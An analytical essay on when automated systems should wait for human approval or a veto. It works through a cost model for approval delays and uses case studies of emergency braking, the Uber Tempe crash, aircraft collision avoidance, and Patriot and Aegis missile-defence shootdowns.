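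A longer countdown won't help a guard who never looks at the camera. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes *trigger failures*, in which the stop signal never starts the stop process. If one guard in five isn't looking, the share of successful vetoes drops from 70% to 56%. Even if the other guards had unlimited time, it would reach only 80%. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend conspicuous stop signals partly for this reason, and a designer could make the system sound a tone when the camera detects movement.

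The race model assumes that the go and stop processes run independently. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* relaxes that assumption, which may be necessary for machines too. For example, a fast-spreading fire could lead the controller to shorten the countdown while smoke obscures the guard's camera picture. The guard would then respond most slowly when the countdown was shortest, and calculations that treated response time and countdown length as unrelated would usually overstate how often vetoes succeed.

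The laboratory figure of 348 milliseconds is the time people take to obey an instruction to stop. In a veto window, they first have to work out whether there is a reason to stop, so the figure is at best a lower limit.

### When asking does more harm than acting

Even when the window is long enough on average, some answers will be late. If the AI needs approval before it acts, a late answer means it does nothing, which is the right outcome only if the alarm was false. Whether to require approval therefore depends on how often people answer late, how well they judge when they answer on time, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

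Let q be the chance that the threat is real and p the chance that the human answer is late. When people answer in time, they correctly reject a share r of false threats and wrongly reject a share w of real ones. Let F be the harm from a false activation and M the harm from a missed threat.

A fully automatic system acts on every alarm, so its average cost is (1 − q)F. With prior approval, a false activation happens only when the answer is on time and the person fails to reject it. That brings the cost of false activations down to (1 − q)(1 − p)(1 − r)F. But approval also adds missed threats, either because the answer was late or because the person wrongly said no. These cost q[p + (1 − p)w]M. Approval is better when the saving is larger than the added cost:

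(1 − q)[p + (1 − p)r]F > q[p + (1 − p)w]M.

Suppose that 90% of alarms are real (q = 0.9), that people who answer in time reject half of the false alarms (r = 0.5) and 5% of the real ones (w = 0.05), and that a false activation does five times as much harm as a missed threat (F = 5, M = 1). If 2% of answers are late, requiring human approval prevents 0.255 units of harm per alarm and causes 0.062, so it is clearly worthwhile. If 60% are late, it prevents 0.40 and causes 0.558, so the automatic system is better. The two do equally well when about 34% of answers are late.

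The saving goes up with lateness because a late answer blocks false activations too. At the extreme, when every answer is late, prior approval amounts to switching the system off. If false activations cost ten times as much as missed threats in this example, a system that never acted would be better than one that always acted. Approval would then be the better choice however late people were, provided they rejected false threats at least as often as real ones. Lateness therefore counts against approval only when acting on every alarm is better than never acting. (If silence lets the action go ahead, late answers make no difference to whether asking is better than acting automatically.)

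Lateness and judgment are separate terms in the inequality, but hurry affects both. Swaroop and colleagues found that when people saw the AI's advice first, they departed from 59% of its poor recommendations if they had time and 41% if they were rushed. With those values for r and nothing else changed, the tolerable share of late answers in this example would fall from 38% to 29%. The experiment used puzzles about aliens, so its rates won't carry over to fire alarms, but hurry will probably lower r there too. Urging people to answer faster may therefore reduce both p and r, and the net effect could be good or bad.

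The calculation also compares human approval only with a machine that acts on every alarm, though a better machine might filter out some of the false ones. It treats all mistakes of the same type as equally bad, though a false activation may only empty a few cylinders or may kill someone.

### Short windows, long queues and broken links

Answers can be late for three different reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. First, there may be too little time for any person to answer, as there was with the car. More staff or a better network would not have helped, because even a driver who expected to brake needed more than half a second.

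The window may also be long enough for one decision while too many decisions arrive. If each takes thirty seconds, one person can make at most 120 an hour, without ever looking away or spending longer on a difficult case. In practice the limit is lower, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly thirty seconds, the average wait before the person starts on a request is

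30 × u / [2 × (1 − u)] seconds,

where u is the share of the person's time that the requests take up. At 60 requests an hour, u is 0.5 and the average wait is 15 seconds. At 100 an hour, it is 75 seconds. With a sixty-second window, the typical request would then expire before anyone looked at it, even though the person could in theory handle 120.

People can get through more requests by spending less time on each, but they may make more mistakes. Among Swaroop and colleagues' volunteers who saw the advice first, the unhurried ones solved puzzles at a rate of about 47 an hour and the hurried ones at about 88, but the hurried ones also followed more bad advice. A manager who looked only at the length of the queue would miss those mistakes. Hiring a second person shortens the queue without rushing anyone, as long as the two don't need to agree on each answer.

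Slow or broken links cause delays even when the person is quick and has nothing else to do. If a remote operator receives the question and sends the answer through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, signal travel alone takes almost half a second. That would use up nearly all of the time available in the car example.

When the communications link between the human and the AI fails, every answer is late until the link is restored. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, expect military units to work with communications that are "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited" and to have less time to make decisions. A link's average reliability can be misleading, because a connection that works 99% of the time may fail mainly when an enemy jams it, which is also when most real threats arrive.

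The three problems can easily occur together. A large fire may set off thirty alarms within a minute, shorten the time to decide on each, and burn through the cable to the guard's desk. Testing the system with one alarm on a quiet evening would not reveal these problems.

### Answering without judging

Some time limits are long enough for a person to answer but too short for them to judge. The guard might need two seconds to press the button and thirty to check the cameras and the sign-in sheet. With a ten-second limit, nearly every answer would arrive on time, but few guards would have checked anything. Similarly, after an urgent takeover, drivers can have their hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake but little idea of what is in the next lane.

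This range has no sharp limits. A guard who has just walked past the server room may know within a second that it is empty, while one who has just come on shift may need several minutes. Judgment also worsens gradually as time gets shorter. The rushed volunteers in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment still did slightly better than the AI alone.

A person who has stopped judging altogether rejects real and false threats at the same rate, so r equals w and the inequality reduces to (1 − q)F > qM, which holds when never acting is better than always acting. The person's answers then provide no information, and rejecting threats at random, equally often, would work just as well. If the person says yes to everything, requiring approval only adds a risk of acting too late.

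Approval can become worse than the automatic system well before that point. If 2% of answers are late, as in the earlier example, but people now reject 10% of false threats and 8% of real ones, approval prevents losses of 0.059 per alarm and adds losses of 0.089, so the automatic system is better. Approval was clearly worthwhile with the same 2% of late answers when people could still tell many of the false threats from the real ones.

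Any log of response times shows when people answered too late, but not whether they could still tell real alarms from false ones. To check that, an organisation has to know which alarms were false and compare how often people rejected those with how often they rejected the real ones. False alarms may be too rare for this comparison, so the organisation might have to mix in drills.

Response times can be misleading about how much time people need. Suppose a company's guards respond in eight seconds on average, so it cuts the limit from sixty seconds to fifteen. The guards will probably respond faster, as drivers did in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled. The new response times will then seem to confirm that fifteen seconds was enough.

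## Why do emergency brakes and aircraft collision systems act without asking?

As the earlier braking example showed, when a car is about to hit something, there can be too little time to ask the driver. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) therefore decides whether to brake, and brakes without asking for approval. FMVSS 127, a detailed standard the United States adopted in 2024, shows fairly precisely what the system may do and what the driver still controls.

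### From a warning to full braking

A radar, a camera or both measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. When the software predicts a collision, it warns the driver. If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds force, and if the driver does nothing, it brakes by itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's rule adopting the standard, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), treats all three stages as one system.

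eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the car to warn the driver with a pulsing sound and a red symbol, and to turn the radio down as the sound begins. The system must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In one series of track tests, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h with nobody touching the brake, and it must not make contact. In another series, at 70 to 100 km/h, a robot presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (four tenths of the acceleration of gravity). A car on a dry road can brake at about 0.9 g, so the robot stands in for a driver who reacts promptly but brakes at less than half strength, and the system has to supply the rest of the braking.

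The standard doesn't specify how far ahead of the braking the warning must come. When carmakers asked for more precision, NHTSA (2024) replied that safety did not require any particular interval, although the warning should not come after the braking. It also declined to define an "imminent" collision. Manufacturers decide when to warn and when to brake, as long as their choice is not clearly wrong. The warning therefore doesn't guarantee the driver time to veto the braking. Depending on the car and the situation, the driver may have a second or two, or almost no time.

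Some situations leave very little time even for the machine. In one test, a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, calculated that a narrow car would have about 0.35 seconds to identify the pedestrian and start braking, or 0.15 seconds if every permitted deviation in the test layout shortened the time available. NHTSA accepted that 0.15 seconds was stricter than it had intended and changed the layout. But even 0.35 seconds is only half the time a driver needs to brake at an expected signal.

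Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works under a standing authorisation. Congress required the equipment, engineers set the thresholds, and the driver at most chose to buy the car. The authorisation covers only imminent collisions ahead and permits only braking. These limits also make the separation condition fairly easy to meet, because the system cannot steer the car into another lane or onto the pavement, and the worst likely result of braking is that the car behind runs into it.

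### What the driver keeps

Drivers keep the chance to act first. A driver who brakes early and hard enough will never notice the system.

It is less certain that the driver can override the braking. FMVSS 127 doesn't require the braking to stop when the driver steers away or presses the accelerator, and NHTSA confirms that the rule doesn't specify how the system should respond to steering. The tests don't show whether pressing the accelerator would stop the braking, because the test driver releases it within half a second of the warning unless cruise control is on. UN Regulation No. 152, the equivalent standard in Europe and many other countries, requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking, for example by flooring the accelerator.

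The American standard, published in the eCFR, is stricter about off switches. It bans any control that exists only to disable AEB, except in vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies. (Police sometimes ram a suspect's car on purpose.) A manufacturer may let AEB switch off when the driver selects tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or turns on another system that would interfere with it. AEB must come back on each time the driver starts the car, except in low-range off-road driving. A light must come on to alert the driver when AEB cannot meet the standard.

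Carmakers wanted a general off switch for automatic emergency braking, for use on racetracks, in parades and when there are problems such as a roof-mounted kayak overhanging the windscreen and interfering with the sensors. Volkswagen submitted data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers can switch the system off. In over 12 million trips, they did so less than 0.005% of the time. NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States.

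That reply is rather weak, since it gives no reason to expect Americans to use the switch more. A better objection to the data is that the European cars met the UN regulation, which allows some contact in tests and so lets the brakes come on later. Drivers might switch off a system built for the American standard more often if it brakes earlier.

### Fewer crashes and some needless braking

Some cars have the warning but not the automatic braking, so researchers can estimate what the braking adds. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared police-reported crash rates for the same models with and without each system. Cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither system, and cars with both did so 50% less often. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety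 (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with the government, found a wider gap in 2022, with reductions of 16% for the warning alone and 49% for both.

A larger PARTS study in 2025 matched carmakers' equipment records with police reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). The overall reduction in front-to-rear crashes was again 49%, as Ford Authority's *Automatic Emergency Braking Has Cut Rear End Crashes in Half* (2025) reported, and it reached 52% in newer models. NHTSA cites an IIHS estimate of a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes.

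The studies didn't assign these systems to drivers at random, and people who paid extra for early versions may have been more careful anyway. Still, the results for the combined system are very similar across studies, and in all of them a warning alone does much less. This would be expected if many of the drivers who need help respond slowly or not at all.

Cicchino also found that cars with both the warning and AEB were about 20% more likely to be hit from behind, whereas cars with only the warning were somewhat less likely. When a car stops suddenly, the driver behind must also brake quickly to avoid a crash. Some studies use crashes in which a car is struck from behind to estimate how much cars are exposed to traffic. If AEB makes those crashes more common, these studies will overstate its benefit.

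Emergency braking systems sometimes brake when they don't need to. They may react to a metal plate in the road, or to a parked car that seems to be straight ahead because the road curves. In 2024, the US regulator stepped up an investigation of nearly three million Hondas after reports of unexpected braking that included dozens of crashes and injuries.

FMVSS 127 tests for false activation by driving the car at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, but NHTSA answered that such small decelerations are hard to tell from wind or engine drag and unlikely to cause a crash. Suppliers objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any particular test. The agency conceded that the two tests are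 "by no means comprehensive" and relies on its power to treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

It also considered requiring cars to record the details whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h, but left that out. Volkswagen had pointed out that judging whether an activation was justified usually takes camera images, which most cars could not store. So there is much better evidence on the crashes AEB prevents than on how often it brakes for no reason.

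Designers accept some false braking because drivers would nearly always answer too late if asked, so the system must either always act or never act. If a driver meets a real emergency once every 200,000 kilometres and the system brakes falsely once every 50,000, four out of five activations are false. The system is still worth having if a missed emergency does more than four times as much harm as a false activation. That is easily true on an empty road, but it might not be with a lorry close behind.

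### How late can the brakes wait?

Designers can reduce false activations by making the machine wait. Three seconds before a predicted crash, the driver may be about to brake, or the car ahead may be about to turn off. A second and a half later, many of these apparent emergencies have ended. The ideal time to act is therefore the *last useful moment*, the latest point at which the machine can still prevent the harm. Waiting until then also gives the person as much time as possible to act first. But it leaves a smaller margin for error, because a wet road or worn tyres can make the last useful moment come earlier than the machine expects.

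How late a machine can act and still prevent a crash depends on what it can do. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s², and its driver can swerve two metres sideways with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The swerve takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. To stop behind a stationary car, braking must begin 0.7 seconds before the predicted impact at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds before it at 80 km/h. At 80 km/h, the machine must therefore start braking about half a second before an alert driver's last chance to steer around the car.

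Honda, Nissan and others argued that if FMVSS 127 forbids any contact at 80 km/h, cars will have to brake on less certain evidence and while drivers still have another way to avoid a crash. NHTSA answered that swerving works only if an adjacent lane has enough room and the driver can handle the car at that speed. It also expects well-designed systems to avoid false braking, for example by recognising that the road curves.

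The agency is probably right that few drivers would swerve safely, since someone who has not reacted 1.4 seconds before a crash is unlikely to be planning a manoeuvre. But the carmakers are right that there is a trade-off, because a requirement to avoid all contact makes the system act earlier than one that allows a bump at 10 km/h.

In 2024, the agency thought carmakers could do this by September 2029. One 2023 model had avoided contact at least once in every test with a vehicle ahead. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run had risen from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024.

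On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, said that the technology had improved less than expected and that 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, so it has at least partly reopened the carmakers' objection.

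The National Consumers League (2026) condemned the proposal the same day. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called it "an unnecessary delay" in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) and pointed out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also found it odd that the government was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

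The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those systems only had to meet a much lower standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could satisfy the industry's voluntary pledge by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in a single test at 12 or 25 miles per hour, although many current systems do far better. The agency itself estimated in 2024 that the new standard would save at least 362 lives a year. A two-year delay is hard to justify unless brakes introduced on the original schedule would cause a lot of harm by misfiring, and the agency is only now collecting the data that could show whether they would.

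### A one-second pause in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

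The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path from scratch. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It calculated 1.2 seconds before the impact that she was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her.

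It then waited for a second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it was worried about false alarms. The software held back hard braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it sounded no alarm when the delay began. The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone, according to the NTSB, and looked up only about a second before the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. Uber had programmed it to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether, so it did not brake hard to reduce the impact speed. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

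On a rough calculation, steady braking at the software's own limit of 7 metres per second squared from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. That ignores the time the brakes need to build up force, so the real reduction would have been smaller. Uber's modified Volvo also came with its own AEB, which Uber disabled when its software was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated twenty versions of the crash with that system working. The car avoided Herzberg in seventeen and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

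Uber's action suppression was a delay that always lasted one second, however little time was left, so it only slightly resembled waiting for the last useful moment. In Tempe, it used up nearly all the remaining time. The operator had no way of knowing that the delay had started, so it was neither a veto window nor a request for approval. If the operator did nothing, the car kept driving by default.

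The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. After the crash, it removed action suppression and let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

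### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on the F-16 fighter in 2014, comes much closer to the ideal. Its computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. The system intervenes only when the path no longer clears the ground by a set margin. It then performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

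Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. A system that intervened whenever the ground was close would ruin their attacks, and they would soon turn it off. The designers therefore ranked three requirements: first do no harm, then do not get in the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. The system acts so late that a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so already. Its display shows two arrowheads that move towards each other as the moment of intervention approaches, and the pilot can override the recovery.

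Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on. In 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 blacked out during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep, supersonic dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, rightly decided in time that the student had to recover and shouted at him over the radio to do so, but could not fly the student's aircraft for him. The student regained consciousness only as the automatic system was pulling the aircraft out of the dive.

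The F-16 is an easier case than a car because the ground does not move and the automatic recovery is about as good as anything the pilot could do. A car's emergency brake, by contrast, might prevent the driver from making a swerve that would have worked better. The F-16's system does depend on an accurate map and an accurate position for the aircraft.

### When the machine decides and the pilot flies

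Airliners divide the decision differently to avoid each other. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. It first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues an order such as "climb" or "descend", usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots fly the manoeuvre, and the designers assume they will begin within five seconds.

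TCAS reverses the division in which a person decides whether to act and a machine works out how. The machine decides that the aircraft must manoeuvre and in which direction, and the pilot carries out the manoeuvre. In five seconds, a pilot can start a gentle climb but can hardly work out at night where another aircraft is going. The two aircraft must also move in compatible directions, and crews judging separately might both descend.

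Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children on a school trip, and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic controller responsible for them was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and part of his warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS ordered it to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend.

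The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction between TCAS and the controller but followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had ordered. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

The German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS order, and that the rules on such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. Some of the material available to the Russian crew treated TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS order to climb. The violent manoeuvres injured about a hundred people.

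In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

Under the new rule, crews lost the benefit of anything the controller might have known that the machine did not, but each crew could rely on the other to follow the coordinated orders. Because pilots had so little discretion left, they also had less reason to fly the manoeuvre themselves. In 2009, Airbus gained approval for an autopilot on its A380 that carries out TCAS orders by itself, while the pilots watch and can take over.

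## Who decides to fire in missile defence?

Air defence crews, like the pilots of two converging airliners, often have only seconds to decide. But firing by mistake can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, so armed forces have been reluctant to let a machine decide to fire. Even so, several systems in service since the 1980s can do so.

### From radar contact to launch

The US Army designed Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system, to shoot down aircraft, and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which two soldiers watch the screens. The Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes the sequence from detection to impact. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for the Army since the late 1970s, shows in *Patriot Wars* (2017) where people can intervene.

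| Step | What the system does | Where a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar finds an object and starts to track it. | Only beforehand, by choosing where the radar looks |
| Identification | The computer compares the object's speed and path with stored profiles, and a radio signal asks it to identify itself. | An operator can label the object friendly, hostile or unknown. |
| Threat ranking | The computer puts hostile objects in order of urgency. | An operator can deal with a different one first. |
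| Assignment | The computer picks a launcher and a missile. | An operator can take launchers out of use. |
| Launch | The computer sends the launch command. | An operator must approve the launch or can only stop it, depending on the mode. |
| Flight | The radar guides the missile towards the target. | An operator can abort the missile. |

Identifying the target often matters more than the decision to launch, because few operators will refuse to fire once the screen shows a ballistic missile heading for the battery. According to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, a Patriot crew can separately set identification to automatic or manual and engagement to automatic or semi-automatic. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, a person approves every shot but relies on the machine to identify the target. With manual identification and automatic engagement, the person who labels an object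 hostile has in effect ordered the system to fire at it.

Commanders also decide in advance what a crew may do about objects it cannot identify. Under the American order "weapons tight", a crew may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, while under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. An aircraft with a broken radio is therefore much safer under "weapons tight".

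### What a person approves by switching on a mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs an operator's prior approval to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The time the operator has to veto the shot depends on how fast the computer gets ready to fire.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system briefly in service in the 1970s to stop Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard almost completely separated whether to act from how to act. A person authorised the battle, and the computer then controlled it. Hawley thinks that was reasonable at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistaken identity is much more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence what the computer did next.

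When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to take part in each step. Hawley argues that apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles then led the Army to trust the mode too much.

The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, gives commanders finer control. Its crew can write rules called doctrine statements. One might cover any unidentified object within 20 kilometres that is flying towards the ship below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. The captain decides which rules to activate. Depending on the setting, Aegis either prepares the shot and waits for a person to fire, or fires by itself at anything that matches the rule. A crew member can also turn a key that blocks all launches.

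Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is the last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it searches, picks a target, fires and checks whether the target is still coming. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second, the gun is effective from 1,500 metres, and it must destroy the missile at least 500 metres away so that the wreckage doesn't hit the ship. The gun then has 3.3 seconds, and it needs some of that for firing. A sailor could hardly make a considered decision in the rest.

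People therefore decide whether to turn Phalanx on, and both choices have gone wrong. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Its Phalanx was on standby and never fired. In October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. The gun had correctly tracked an object falling near the ship, but it did not check what was behind the target.

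Someone who turns on an automatic mode gives a standing authorisation to fire on a class of targets over a period, rather than judging each target. How much they have approved depends on what will fly past in that time. Turning the mode on for an hour is a far more serious decision beside an airline route than in the middle of an empty ocean, where there is little risk to anyone friendly.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

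During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery queried it by radio and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, within their rules. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

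The crew had very little information apart from the symbol. Patriot's software profile of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that the cockpit probably did not show. The aircraft might also have identified itself with a second, simpler code, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the sky in which a friendly aircraft would have stood out.

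The crew had about a minute according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The figures may start from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the computer classified it as a missile. The difference matters because a minute might have been enough to call the neighbouring battery, while ten seconds is barely enough to react.

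It is also uncertain which mode Patriot was in. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch but does not name a mode, while Hawley writes as if the system had been in automatic mode. The crew therefore either approved the shot or chose not to stop it, and either way they accepted the machine's identification, as the Army had taught them to do. British investigators found that Patriot training stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, and paid little attention to spotting false alarms. The investigators also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight, because waiting too long could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

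After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This added a form of prior approval to a system that otherwise had none.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an Iraqi missile near Karbala in central Iraq. The object was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that the two batteries and their command centre had reinforced one another's mistake. Their agreement was weak evidence of a missile if they shared the same source of error. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars.

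The officer in charge at battalion level then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. He didn't know, or had forgotten under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired, and the missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, broadly fits this account. According to the summary, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles launched, and the soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining that status.

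The officer thought he could still decide whether to fire, but his order had already allowed the batteries to do so. Had they been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers. An improvised approval step is dangerous if the person using it doesn't know what the machine will do next.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. White's father said the missiles had destroyed the aircraft in under ten seconds. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, and that seems right, because ten seconds is very little time to realise that an order has had an unexpected effect, work out that the target is friendly and send the abort command. Central Command decided against any punishment.

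### Rare mistakes and crowded skies

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. Patriot did well as a missile defence. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of them did any damage.

But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over the same thirty days, so the two wrongful shootdowns amount to an error rate of about one in 20,000 flights. They still made up 18% of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units, because there were so few real targets. At the same error rate, a crew that left the system on automatic while 2,000 friendly flights passed would have about a one in ten chance of shooting one down.

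The Board concluded that the Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks but used them in airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended repairing the radio identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises, and improving Patriot's links to other radars. It also wanted operators to have more control over the system, supported by new software, displays and training.

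A separate approval step would probably have saved the F/A-18 by giving the officer another chance to check. It would have helped the Tornado less, because the crew that fired on it may already have had a chance to say no but had no reason to use it. The identification codes, a working data link and a narrower missile profile would each have helped that crew more than an extra approval step.

To address this, the Army tested new software and a larger command team at battalion level in 2006, because it believed two people in a van could no longer run a battle alone. Hawley reports that wrongful shootdowns like those of 2003 remained all too frequent in the test. He attributes much of this to training, which still drilled crews in routines instead of teaching them to recognise situations the computer handles badly.

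### USS Vincennes

Having a person approve every shot, as the Patriot cases might suggest, would not prevent every mistaken one. On 3 July 1988, people made the decision to fire, with more time than either Patriot crew had, and shot down an airliner.

About a year after the attack on the Stark, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They called it repeatedly on emergency frequencies and got no answer. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left late. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the plane.

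Vincennes had Aegis, and its recordings showed that the radar had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The Pentagon's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort what they saw. The main displays did not show changes in altitude directly, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen during a gun battle.

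People misread the machine's correct data in 1988 and believed its incorrect output in 2003. Full automation might still not have saved the airliner in 1988. The system would have held fire if its rule covered only descending aircraft, but it would have shot the airliner down sooner if its rule was to fire at anything the crew had labelled hostile.

The Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, forcing its crew to eject. Another missile narrowly missed a second jet, according to Task & Purpose. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the first jet's crew watched the launch and at first assumed the ship was firing at a drone. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of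 an engagement.

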